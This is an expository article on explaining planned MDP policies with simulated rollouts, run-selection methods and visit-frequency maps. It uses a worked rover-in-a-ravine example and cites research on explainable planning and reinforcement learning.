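# Explaining planned policies under uncertainty with simulated rollouts and visit-frequency maps

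## The planner, its policy and the example used throughout

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence and operations research in which a program works out what to do before anyone acts. Planning under uncertainty deals with actions that can have more than one outcome, such as when a wheel slips or a student fails a course. These problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes (MDPs), which date from the 1950s. In *Discovering hidden structure in factored MDPs*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) describe applications ranging from military operations planning to controlling a Mars rover. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* adds transportation, healthcare and communication, and notes that the ability to explain these systems to non-technical users has lagged behind their adoption.

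A planner that solves an MDP returns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Few people can read a policy directly. An explainer can instead run it many times in simulation and show where the runs go, how they differ from those of an alternative, and how much their results vary. One common display is a visit map, which colours each place by its visit frequency, the expected number of times a run enters it.

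### States, actions and the planner's model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward or cost for acting. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) also includes a horizon (the number of future steps the planner considers) and a discount factor (a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less). "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

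The transition probabilities and the rewards form the planner's model. People write this model by hand or estimate it from data, and it may differ from the real world. Khan and colleagues built an MDP to advise undergraduates on which courses to choose, and estimated its probabilities from the records of 14,000 students.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, define a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, and a policy as a mapping from any state to an action. When outcomes depend on chance, a fixed sequence is usually not enough, because nobody knows in advance which state the system will be in at later steps.

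### The ravine example

A rover has to reach a goal. It spends 1 hour at Start and then takes either a ravine or a ridge. In each hour in the ravine, it reaches the goal with probability 0.7, stays in the ravine with probability 0.2 and gets stuck with probability 0.1. A stuck rover waits 20 hours before a rescue brings it to the goal. The ridge is slower but carries no risk. It has five cells, each of which takes 1 hour. From the first ridge cell, the rover can also descend into the ravine.

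| State | Action | Hours | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | take the ravine | 1 | Ravine |
| Start | take the ridge | 1 | Ridge 1 |
| Ravine | drive on | 1 | Goal (0.7), Ravine (0.2), Stuck (0.1) |
| Ridge 1 | stay on the ridge | 1 | Ridge 2 |
| Ridge 1 | descend | 1 | Ravine |
| Ridge 2 to 5 | drive on | 1 per cell | the next cell, or Goal after Ridge 5 |
| Stuck | wait | 20 | Goal |
| Goal | none | 0 | the run ends |

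The rover's operators have a deadline of 12 hours. The planner minimises expected hours, and the deadline plays no part in its calculation.

To solve the problem, the planner needs a value for each state and for each action. Write V(s) for the lowest expected number of hours from state s to the goal. The value of an action, or Q-value, is the expected number of hours if the rover takes that action now and follows the best policy afterwards:

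Q(s, a) = hours(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and P is the probability of reaching it. V(s) is the smallest Q-value available in s. This is the cost-minimising version of Bellman's equation. Khan and colleagues use the reward-maximising version, which is equivalent if the hours are made negative. The ravine example has no discounting, so an hour counts the same whether it comes early or late in the run.

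The calculation goes backwards from the goal. A stuck rover has 20 hours left. A rover on the second ridge cell has 4. The ravine takes slightly more work, because the rover may still be there an hour later, so the value of the ravine appears on both sides of its own equation:

V(Ravine) = 1 + 0.2 × V(Ravine) + 0.1 × 20

Solving this gives 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 hours. The rover spends an average of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 hours driving in the ravine, and its chance of ever getting stuck there is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, which together give 1.25 + 0.125 × 20 = 3.75 hours.

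At the first ridge cell, staying on the ridge takes 5 more hours. Descending takes 1 + 3.75 = 4.75 more hours, so the planner would send the rover down. At Start, the ravine route takes 1 + 3.75 = 4.75 hours, while taking the ridge and staying on it takes 6, so the planner sends the rover into the ravine.

At Start, the Q-value of taking the ridge is 5.75 hours, while staying on the ridge takes 6. The Q-value is lower because it assumes the best policy from the second action onward, and that policy leaves the ridge at the first opportunity. Someone who asks about "the ridge" almost certainly means the 6-hour trip, so comparing Q-values could mislead them.

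A rollout is one simulated run of the policy. The program places the rover at Start, then repeatedly applies the policy's action and draws the next state from the transition probabilities, adding up the hours until the rover reaches the goal. The most common rollout goes from Start to the goal with one hour in the ravine, takes 2 hours and has probability 0.7. A rollout in which the rover gets stuck in its first hour in the ravine takes 22 hours and has probability 0.1. The average over many rollouts is close to 4.75 hours.

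### Why a table of actions or an expected value is not enough

The complete policy for the ravine example is to take the ravine from Start, descend from the first ridge cell, and take the only available action everywhere else. Even with a policy this short, a reader could mistake the instruction to descend from the ridge for part of the route, when a rover that follows the policy from Start never reaches the ridge. A table of actions gives such an instruction the same prominence as the decision at Start, so the reader has to trace the transitions to find out which rows matter.

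Realistic problems have far too many states for anyone to read the whole table. The course-advising MDP of Khan and colleagues covers only 4 core and 7 elective courses, but it has 117.4 million states, because each state combines several variables and every added variable multiplies the number of combinations. Reading one row a second without a break would take more than three and a half years. Their second problem, a system that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands, has 207,360 states.

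Some planners, such as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), do not produce a policy table. MCTS builds a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation, simulates promising actions more often, and returns an action for the current state. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, observe that users of such a planner may see only the selected action or raw statistics from the tree. In one of their tests, on a simulated frozen lake with holes in the ice, the average value was −0.733 for moving left, −0.761 for moving right and −0.789 for moving down. A user can tell from these values that moving left scored highest, but not what the agent was trying to avoid.

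The shortest possible justification for an action is that it has the highest expected value. Poupart, Khan and Black (2010), in *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, call this the most primitive explanation and list three difficulties with it. Many factors contribute to the value, its computation is complex, and the number reflects only a preference unless it stands for something tangible such as money or time.

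The last of these does not apply to the ravine example, whose values are hours, but the other two do. Waiting for rescue accounts for 2.5 of the 4.75 expected hours, although seven runs in eight involve no rescue. Few runs last close to 4.75 hours. 84% take 2 or 3 hours, one in eight takes 22 or more, and only about one in thirty takes 4 or 5. An operator who hears only the average would be misled about nearly every trip.

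The answer is also somewhat circular. The planner always picks the action with the best expected value, so the statement is true of every action it picks. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, warn against explanations that state the obvious, such as answering "why did you do that?" with "because it got me closer to the goal". In their view, the questioner wants information that the system has and the questioner lacks. They also reject justifying a choice by showing the planner's heuristic values (its internal estimates of distance to the goal) unless someone translates those values into terms that mean more to the user.

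### What will it do, why not something else, and what could go wrong?

*What will it do?* A user can read the steps of an ordinary plan, although *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) points out that this becomes hard when a plan has hundreds or thousands of them. A policy has no list of steps and can produce a different run each time, so somebody has to work out what those runs look like. There is some evidence that users want this wider view. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, showed 82 people sample explanations of an agent crossing a grid with traps and a monster. The participants tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action. This pilot survey measured preferences, so it does not establish that the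 participants understood the policy any better.

The question *Why not something else?* has the most evidence behind it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) sorts 168 questions that users asked about plans. Almost 90% were contrastive, meaning they compared what the planner did with something it might have done. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out, and another 35 asked why the planner used one action in a given state rather than another. Only 6 were "what" questions, but that figure is probably a poor guide to what users would ask about policies, because these plans were timed sequences of actions with no randomness, so users could already see what would happen.

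Users often don't state the alternative they have in mind, which the literature calls the foil. Fox and colleagues suggest that "why did you do A?" frequently means "I would have done B". The students who tried Khan and colleagues' course adviser kept asking why one action was better than another, especially when they had preferred a different course.

Chakraborti and colleagues give two reasons why users need such answers, and each calls for a different remedy. The user may have the same model as the planner but be less able to calculate with it. An operator who knows every probability in the ravine, for example, may still not see that they work out to 3.75 hours. Or the user may have a different model, such as one in which the ravine is more treacherous than the planner assumes. In that case, showing the operator more arithmetic will not help until the disagreement about the ravine is made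 explicit.

*What could go wrong?* Lu and colleagues note that even a reasonable action may lead to failure in a stochastic setting, so a user who has accepted the policy still needs to know how it can fail. In the ravine example, the rover gets stuck in one run in eight, and those runs take at least 22 hours, missing the 12-hour deadline. The ridge route always takes 6 hours. An operator who cares mainly about the deadline has good reason to prefer the ridge, even though the planner made no mistake.

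Fox and colleagues discuss a closely related case, in which a user asks why the planner's choice is safer or cheaper but judges it by a different measure from the one the planner optimised. They think pointing out the difference is a valid answer, provided the plan is better by the planner's measure. That seems right, but the operator also needs to know how much the difference matters, which requires the spread of outcomes as well as the average. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) sets a useful standard, by which users understand an agent's decisions when they can correctly judge whether those decisions fit their own goals, values and preferences.

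### Planned and learned policies

All of this assumes that the explainer has something to simulate. Baier and colleagues distinguish planning, which derives decisions from a model of the task, from reinforcement learning, which derives them from experience in an environment or a simulator. Both can produce a policy for an MDP, and the policies may look identical.

Planning a policy requires a model, so the explainer can draw rollouts from the same probabilities that the planner used. Enough rollouts will reproduce the planner's figure of 4.75 hours, even if that figure does not match real trips. Suppose the real chance of getting stuck is 0.15 an hour instead of 0.10, and the chance of reaching the goal is 0.65. Real trips through the ravine then average 6 hours, no better than the ridge, while the rollouts still average 4.75.

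A learned policy may come without any model. In Q-learning, which Saulières (2026) describes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the agent repeatedly adjusts its estimates of the Q-values using the transitions it experiences. It can end up with good estimates for every action but no record of the probabilities that produced them. If the agent trained in a simulator that still exists, the explainer can run the policy there. Otherwise, the explainer can train a separate model to predict the next state and simulate with that, as van der Waa and colleagues propose. The agent did not use this model to choose its actions, and the model's errors affect every rollout, so the explainer has to check its predictions against real transitions before relying on the simulated runs.

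## Running and choosing simulated rollouts

Running a rollout requires deciding where it starts, when it stops, which probabilities it draws from and how to make it repeatable. Each choice can change what a reader concludes about the policy.

### Setting up the simulation

*Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2016) defines rollouts with two settings that the ravine example has not needed so far. The program draws the start state from a distribution, and it stops any unfinished run at a fixed horizon.

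The ravine example has a single start state, but many real problems have several. The rollouts should then start from each one as often as real runs do. If a third of the rover's trips began on the first ridge cell, a third of the rollouts should begin there.

Cutting runs off at a fixed horizon can distort the average trip time. If the explainer stops runs at the 12-hour deadline and records the unfinished ones as taking 12 hours, the average falls from 4.75 hours to about 3.5, because a run in which the rover gets stuck takes at least 22. It is safer to let each run reach the goal. Where that would take too long, the explainer should mark the runs it cut off as unfinished and leave them out of any average of completed trips.

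To explain why the planner chose the ravine, the rollouts should use the planner's own probabilities. To predict real trips, they should use the best available estimate of the real probabilities but keep the same policy. Solving the problem again with the new probabilities might produce a different policy, and the rollouts would then describe a plan that nobody intends to follow.

The explainer should store each rollout's random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The same seed reproduces the same run, so anyone who doubts a strange run can replay it. The record should also hold the state, action and hours at every step, the total hours, and how the run ended. For a rover that got stuck, it would read: Start, take the ravine, 1 hour; Ravine, drive on, 1 hour; Stuck, wait, 20 hours; Goal, 22 hours in total. Storing only the totals would take less space, but readers couldn't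 see which states the bad runs had in common.

### Why search counts are not visit frequencies

An MCTS planner runs thousands of simulations while deciding what to do, but reusing them as rollouts is a mistake. *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (Wu, 2026) describes four stages in each search simulation. The planner follows actions down the tree from the current state (selection), adds a new state or action to the tree (expansion), continues under a default rule (simulation), and uses the result to update the average value of every action along the way (backup). The MCTS literature also calls the third stage a "rollout", although it is not a run of the finished policy.

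During selection, a common rule called UCB picks the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c × √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through state s, N(s, a) is the number that tried action a there, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, so even a poor action gets some simulations.

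The ravine example shows that search counts can be misleading. Suppose hours are treated as negative rewards and the search's estimates have settled at −4.75 for the ravine and −5.75 for the ridge. After 1,000 simulations from Start, the rule will have sent roughly 85 of them to the ridge if c is 5, and roughly 310 if c is 20. But the policy that takes the higher-valued action never sends the rover to the ridge. A map coloured by search counts would show a fairly busy ridge route, with the amount of traffic depending on the tuning constant c.

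Wu treats the tree-guided and default parts of a simulation as a single policy that changes as the search learns. If he is right, pooling the simulations creates a further problem, because it mixes the behaviour of many policies, most of them less well informed than the final one. The pooled counts don't forecast where the rover will go, but they are still good evidence about the search, which is how Lu and colleagues use them when they give them to a language model.

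Many MCTS planners also replan at every step. They choose one action, observe what happens, and search again from the new state. To simulate such a planner, the explainer has to put the whole planner inside the loop:

1. Run the planner from the current state, with the same search budget it will have in use.
2. Take the action it returns.
3. Draw the next state from the transition probabilities.
4. Repeat until the run ends, keeping or discarding the search tree between steps exactly as the real system does.

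The search is random, so the planner may choose differently on two visits to the same state. With a small search budget, a few unlucky simulations can make the ravine look worse than the ridge, so the planner sometimes takes the ridge. Those trips belong in the rollouts because the real rover would make them too. The planner and the simulated world should draw from separate random number generators. Otherwise, the search may use the same random numbers that decide the next outcome in the rollout.

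These rollouts take a lot of computation. A run of the ravine policy passes through 2.4 states on average before the goal, so 1,050 rollouts with 1,000 search simulations per step would take about 2.5 million search simulations. Using fewer search simulations per step saves time but changes the policy being studied. It is usually better to run fewer rollouts and report a wider margin of error.

### How many runs are enough?

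The number of rollouts needed depends on whether the explainer only has to show that an outcome can happen or also has to estimate how often it does. The rover gets stuck with probability 0.125, so the chance that n rollouts all miss that outcome is 0.875ⁿ. Ten rollouts miss it 26% of the time, and twenty miss it 7% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure at least once, the explainer needs about 3,000 rollouts.

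Measuring a probability takes more runs than merely seeing the outcome. The usual calculation treats the error in the estimate as normally distributed. For a margin of error ε and 95% confidence, it gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / ε²

With p = 0.125 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives about 1,050 runs. Because p is the quantity the explainer is trying to find, the formula has to use either a rough estimate from a first batch of runs or the worst case of p = 0.5, which would require 2,401 runs. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of runs.

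*Efficient Parallel Statistical Model Checking of Biochemical Networks* (2009) cites findings that the interval this approximation produces, called the Wald interval, has unstable coverage even in large samples, meaning that it may contain the true value less often than it should. It fails completely when none of the runs shows the failure. After ten clean runs, the estimated probability of getting stuck and the margin of error are both zero, even though ten runs cannot prove the ravine safe.

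*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) describes methods that maintain their stated coverage whatever the true probability is. One is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which the explainer can calculate from the number of runs and the number of failures. For ten runs without a failure, the 95% interval is 0 to 31%, which reflects much better how little those runs establish. Another is the Okamoto or Hoeffding bound, which requires no guess at p. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives the number of runs as ln(2/α) / (2ε²), where α is the permitted chance of error. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, that is 4,612 runs, over four times the earlier figure.

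Estimating the average hours also takes a large sample, because a few very long trips strongly affect the average. Ravine trip times have a standard deviation of 6.6 hours, so with 100 rollouts the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 hours, slightly more than the 1.25-hour gap between the ravine route and the full ridge route. An explainer who stopped at 100 rollouts could, with bad luck, wrongly report that the planner had chosen the slower route.

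| Aim in the ravine example | Runs |
|---|---|
| See at least one stuck rover, with 95% probability | 23 |
| See at least one stuck rover, with 99% probability | 35 |
| Estimate the average to within half an hour | about 680 |
| Estimate the probability of getting stuck to within 2 percentage points (normal approximation) | about 1,050 |
| The same, with the Hoeffding bound | 4,612 |

The last three rows use 95% confidence. None of these figures allows for errors in the planner's model, which extra runs can't correct.

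### Which runs to show

Nobody will watch a thousand simulated runs, so the explainer should choose a handful to display and calculate visit frequencies from the full set. Saulières counts 13 works that summarise a policy by showing sequences of its behaviour, and much of the difficulty is in choosing which sequences to show.

The most likely run is an obvious one to show. In the ravine example, this is the 2-hour trip, which shows what a normal run looks like but not that the rover can get stuck. In longer problems, the most likely run may not even be typical. If each of 50 steps has a 90% chance of its most likely outcome, the run with all 50 of those outcomes has a probability of about 0.5%. Choosing the most likely outcome at each step can also miss the most likely complete run, because a likely first step may lead to a state with many equally likely continuations. A shortest-path search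 finds the most likely run if the length of each transition is the negative logarithm of its probability.

Random runs are representative in large numbers, but a small sample may not be. For example, about half the time, a sample of five random ravine runs includes none in which the rover gets stuck.

Picking runs by outcome avoids that problem. The explainer could show one quick trip and one that ended in a rescue. Each needs a label saying how often that outcome occurs, because a reader who sees one success and one failure may think they are equally likely. In the ravine example, the labels would be "84% of trips take 2 or 3 hours" and "one trip in eight needs a rescue".

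Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select runs around important states instead. They call a state important if the choice of action there makes a large difference to the result:

importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

Missing a motorway exit would score highly, for example, while choosing between two city streets with similar arrival times would not. HIGHLIGHTS runs the policy and keeps a short list of the most important states so far, replacing the least important whenever it finds a more important one. For each state on the list, it saves a clip that includes the steps before and after, so that viewers can follow it. In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 states each. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list to avoid filling the summary with near-identical scenes.

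The tests of HIGHLIGHTS used three agents that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man and scored about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points on average. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them, earning a bonus if they picked the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people comparing the weakest agent with the strongest, possibly because the strongest took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest comparison. Participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident, so asking people whether a summary helped them is a poor way to evaluate it.

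These are good results for choosing between agents, but a state's importance score doesn't measure its danger. In the ravine example, Start scores 1 hour, the first ridge cell scores 0.25, and the ravine scores zero because the rover has only one action there. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore favour Start, and the clip would go on to show a rescue only by chance. Amir and Amir acknowledge that, because the scores come from the agent's own Q-values, a poor agent may fail to recognise the moments that matter, and that a single terrible action that no agent would take can make a state look important. They also say that a summary should convey how likely its states are, so that viewers don't give one event too much weight.

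*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out another weakness of HIGHLIGHTS, which is that two agents of very different ability can have similar summaries if they behave alike in the most important states. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds on HIGHLIGHTS but uses more than differences in value to choose what to show.

Another option is to describe the runs in words. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) gave a language model written logs of 50 runs per agent and asked it to summarise the agent's behaviour. In a study with 192 participants, about three-quarters thought the text was better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for understanding the agent. But participants did not do significantly better with either format when they had to match a summary to a video of the right agent. They may have liked the text because it spared them from interpreting clips,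 but there is little sign that it helped them understand the agent better.

### Browsing rollouts to find faults

Unlike the people who will use a policy, developers often don't know what they are looking for, so a fixed selection of runs may leave out the one that matters. McGregor and colleagues built a tool called MDPVIS that lets developers explore all the runs. It shows the state variables at a chosen time step as histograms and how they change over time as fan charts, in which shaded bands show how widely the runs spread around the median. Selecting a range in one chart filters the runs in all the others. Once few enough remain, the developer can click on a single run and see its states as images or video.

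In the ravine example, a developer could select every run longer than 20 hours and see that they all pass through Stuck. MDPVIS has exposed less obvious faults in practice. McGregor and colleagues used it on a simulator for deciding which wildfires to suppress. When they filtered the runs to the largest fires, the images showed that fire never spread east or south from where it started. In smaller fires, rectangular patches of harvested timber had hidden this.

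They found another fault when they compared two policies. The weather should have been the same under both, but it differed slightly because the simulator drew its random numbers differently depending on the action. That error would undermine any paired simulation of two policies, which relies on exposing both to the same random events. They also found a bug in someone else's software. In a standard test problem called Mountain Car, they had set the actions to vary at random, yet the fan chart showed no variation between runs. The noise setting had no effect because a parameter name was capitalised incorrectly.

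These cases show that looking at many rollouts can expose errors in both the model and the policy, if the viewer knows what realistic behaviour looks like. The evidence for the tool is otherwise thin. McGregor and colleagues call it anecdotal, and the forestry experts who used MDPVIS were co-authors who worked alongside the student who built it. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether they would have found the same bugs another way.

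### Starting from unusual states

Even a complete set of ordinary rollouts covers only the states that the policy normally reaches. To show what the policy does in other states, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, pause a run at a random point and let a second, exploratory policy take control for a fixed number of steps. The original policy then takes over, and the viewer watches what it does from there. Because the agent moves to the new state by acting in the simulator, that state is guaranteed to be reachable there, whereas a state picked at random might not be.

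They tried this on an agent that had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid but usually failed from another. Participants watched ten videos, then saw the agent in an unfamiliar room and picked its real behaviour from three continuations. Those who had seen runs from unusual states were right 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Those who had seen critical states (where the agent strongly favoured one action) were right 15% of the time, and those who had seen random runs 4%. The first group's advantage over the other two was statistically significant, but each group had only ten people. In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed. The three groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant difference.

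People who had watched only ordinary runs scored far worse than guessing, probably because they had seen the agent succeed and expected it to succeed everywhere. Watching runs from unusual states seems to have removed that false impression but given people little understanding. The test conditions were also favourable, because Frost and colleagues hand-coded an exploratory policy that could reach every part of a simple grid.

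In the ravine example, the exploratory policy could take the ridge at Start and then return control to the planned policy. The rover would descend at once, with the same one-in-eight chance of getting stuck as on the normal route. An operator who planned to drop the rover on the ridge for safety would want to know about this risk, which no ordinary rollout would reveal. The explainer should store these runs separately, because counting them with the rest would record visits to the ridge that the planned policy never makes from Start.

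## Computing and drawing visit-frequency maps

A visit map combines all the stored rollouts into one picture, so the explainer must first define what counts as a visit. In the example, each hour of driving in the ravine counts as one visit, so a rover that takes two hours to get through has visited it twice. A wait for rescue counts as one visit to the stuck state, even though it lasts 20 hours.

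### Two ways to compute visit frequency

The simplest method is to run the policy many times, count the visits to each state and divide by the number of runs. In the ravine example, 1,000 rollouts should produce about 1,000 visits to Start, 1,250 to the ravine and 125 to the stuck state. The relative error is largest for rarely visited states. With 1,000 runs, the 95% margin of error is about 3% of the true figure for the ravine and about 16% for the stuck state.

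The flow equations give the same quantities without sampling. They state that the visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus the visits that arrive from other states. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of how people travel, compare this to the conservation of traffic on a road network. Write d(s) for the visit frequency of state s, μ(s) for the probability that a run starts there, and π(s′) for the policy's action in state s′:

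d(s) = μ(s) + Σ d(s′) × P(s | s′, π(s′))

The sum runs over every state s′ that can lead to s. For the ravine policy, the equations are:

d(Start) = 1

d(Ravine) = 1 × d(Start) + 0.2 × d(Ravine)

d(Stuck) = 0.1 × d(Ravine)

The middle equation gives 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 visits to the ravine, and the last gives 0.125 visits to the stuck state. The ridge cells get zero visits. As a check, the goal receives 0.7 × 1.25 + 0.125 = 1 visit, which is right because every run ends there exactly once. The calculation resembles the one for values but works forward from Start instead of backward from the goal. It requires every run to end eventually, because a policy that could circle forever would have infinite visit counts.

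A program can solve the flow equations as a linear system. It can also start with all the probability at Start, move it forward one step at a time, and add up the probability that passes through each state.

Computing visit frequencies exactly requires the transition probabilities and the policy's action in every reachable state. An MCTS planner that replans at each step doesn't have a table of these actions, so the explainer has to count state visits across rollouts instead. Where both methods are possible, it is worth using both, because a difference larger than the sampling error means one of them has a bug.

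### What to count

Several different quantities go by names like "visit frequency" or "occupancy", and they can produce very different pictures of the same policy.

| Measure | Start | Ravine | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per run | 1 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| Hours per run | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Probability of ever visiting | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Discounted visits (discount factor 0.9 per step) | 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

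The stuck state is the palest of the three on a map of visits but the darkest on a map of hours, because 0.125 visits of 20 hours each make 2.5 hours. Tran and colleagues point out that visit counts represent time only after they are multiplied by the length of each visit. Both maps are correct, but an operator who mistook one for the other would badly misjudge the ravine, so the caption should give the unit. The hours add up to 4.75, which matches the planner's figure for the whole trip.

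The probability of ever visiting a state is usually the best measure for hazards, because people understand "one run in eight gets stuck" without further explanation. It can differ greatly from the average visit count when runs loop. If only one run in a hundred reaches a spot but circles through it a hundred times, that spot averages one visit per run, the same as Start. To calculate the probability from rollouts, the explainer counts each run at most once per state.

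Research on reinforcement learning often uses discounted counts, which multiply a visit at step t by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, so later visits count for less. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies the total by 1 − γ, which makes the figures for all states add up to 1. This is convenient mathematically but can make a map hard to read. If the program treats the rover as staying at the goal for ever, the goal receives 78% of the total in the ravine example, and the states visited on the way look faint. The explainer can leave the goal out before choosing colours. Even then, a discounted map would understate the later parts of the ravine planner's trips, because that planner doesn't discount.

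The related successor representation is a table of expected discounted visits to each state, with one row for each starting state. *SR-Reward* (2025) shows that averaging the rows, weighted by how often runs begin in each state, gives the discounted visit count. This also works without discounting, provided every run ends. If a third of the rover's trips began on the first ridge cell and the rest at Start, the expected visits would be 0.33 for that cell and 0.67 for Start. The ravine and the stuck state would stay at 1.25 and 0.125, because the policy sends the rover down from the ridge at once.

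### Colours, rare states and time

On a linear colour scale, the stuck state is a tenth as dark as the ravine, and a state that one run in a thousand visits would be invisible. A logarithmic scale makes rarely visited states easier to see, but if its pale end is 0.001 visits, the stuck state appears about two-thirds as dark as the ravine. A reader may then think that rovers get stuck two-thirds as often as they drive through the ravine, so a logarithmic map needs a legend with numbers.

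A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so unvisited states need a separate colour. A zero from the flow equations means that the policy cannot reach the state under the planner's model, whereas a zero from 1,000 rollouts means only that no run went there. In the second case, the Clopper–Pearson interval still allows a visit probability of up to 0.37%.

The colours on a visit-frequency map show how often a state is visited, not how bad it is. The explainer should mark serious states with an outline or symbol, however rare they are, and print the figures beside them, such as "Stuck: one run in eight, 20 hours each time." Maps of different policies need the same colour scale, or a reader will see differences that come only from the colouring.

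Adding arrows for the policy's actions also helps, especially if they appear only where the rover goes. The map then leaves out the instruction to descend from the ridge. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) maps policies and occupancies for small grid worlds. In one comparison, two algorithms earned similar distributions of total reward but acted differently along the edges of the grid. One of them, which is rewarded for acting randomly, chose moves towards the boundary that could add to its randomness. Arrows make such differences easy to see, but a map of visits alone could miss them.

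An ordinary visit map also doesn't show when visits happen. *StateCraft* (2026) simulated policies that click on elements of a screen. A policy that clicked blindly reached the third level of depth in 88% of runs, while two that chose real screen elements always reached it. The difference in speed was much larger, as the blind policy typically took 46 steps to get there and the others took one or two.

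The remedy is to draw a separate map for each period. For the ravine policy, the rover's whereabouts are:

| Hour of the trip | Start | Ravine | Stuck | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 4 | 0 | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8% | 12.4% | 86.8% |
| 12 | 0 | under 0.1% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

In this table, a rover that has not arrived by the fifth hour is almost certainly stuck (94%), so an operator has little reason to wait until the deadline to call for help.

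### What averaging removes

Even a set of maps split by time shows averages over many runs. It does not show which states occur in the same run.

Wiltzer and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. Their policy goes to the fork, then turns right with probability 1/2, turns left with probability 1/3 and goes back with probability 1/6. The average map colours both arms, although no run enters both. The reader can guess what happened in a maze that simple, but in other cases the map can suggest a route that doesn't exist.

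Suppose a different rover has to cross two rivers, each with a north bridge and a south bridge. When the water is low, which is half the time, the rover takes the north bridge over the first river and the south bridge over the second. When the water is high, it does the reverse. Each bridge averages 0.5 visits per run. The map shows both north bridges in use, so a reader could easily trace a route over both, but no run takes that route.

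A policy that crossed both north bridges on half its runs and both south bridges on the other half would produce the same map. Suppose a north bridge takes 5 hours to cross and a south bridge takes 1. The original policy always takes 6 hours. The other takes 10 hours on half its runs and 2 hours on the rest, so it also averages 6, and a map of hours would be identical too. But with a deadline of 8 hours, only the second policy would ever be late, on half its runs.

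This can happen because the map shows places and leaves out the water level, which is part of the rover's state. Tran and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in traffic models, where several different sets of paths can produce the same flows on a network's links.

The loss does not matter for a planner that only minimises expected cost, since expected cost depends only on average visits. It does matter for goals such as meeting a deadline. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) write d for the visits in a single run and f for the function of d that the user wants to measure. If f is not linear, the average of f(d) over the runs generally differs from f applied to the average of d. In the bridge example, if f is 1 for a missed deadline and 0 otherwise, then f is 0 for the average trip of 6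 hours, but its average over the second policy's runs is 0.5.

The explainer can recover much of the information lost in a single map by sorting the stored rollouts into groups and drawing a map for each. The ravine example needs two maps, one for the 87.5% of runs that never get stuck and one for the 12.5% that do. The ravine averages 1.25 visits in both maps, so the reader can see that the runs that got stuck did not start with an unusually long drive. For a question about two particular places, the explainer can just report the share of runs that visit both, which is zero for the two north bridges.

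Wiltzer and colleagues go further and train a set of models, each of which represents one possible pattern of visits. They argue that this avoids the errors that build up when a learned model simulates a run step by step. Their aim is to evaluate policies under new rewards and measures of risk. An explainer who has the planner's model can group the rollouts instead.

### Grouping states by their features

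A rover's states lie on a physical map. For Khan and colleagues' course-advising problem, whose 117.4 million states have no physical locations, the explainer could draw a grid with the term along one side and the number of core courses passed along the other. Each cell would show the total visits to all states with those two values.

Visits and hours can be added when states are merged into one cell, but probabilities of ever visiting cannot. If the ravine and the stuck state become a single "trouble" cell, its visits are 1.25 + 0.125 = 1.375. Adding the probabilities gives 1.125, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The explainer has to go back to the rollouts and count each run that enters either state only once. The choice of features also matters a great deal, since the bridge map was misleading because it left out the water level.

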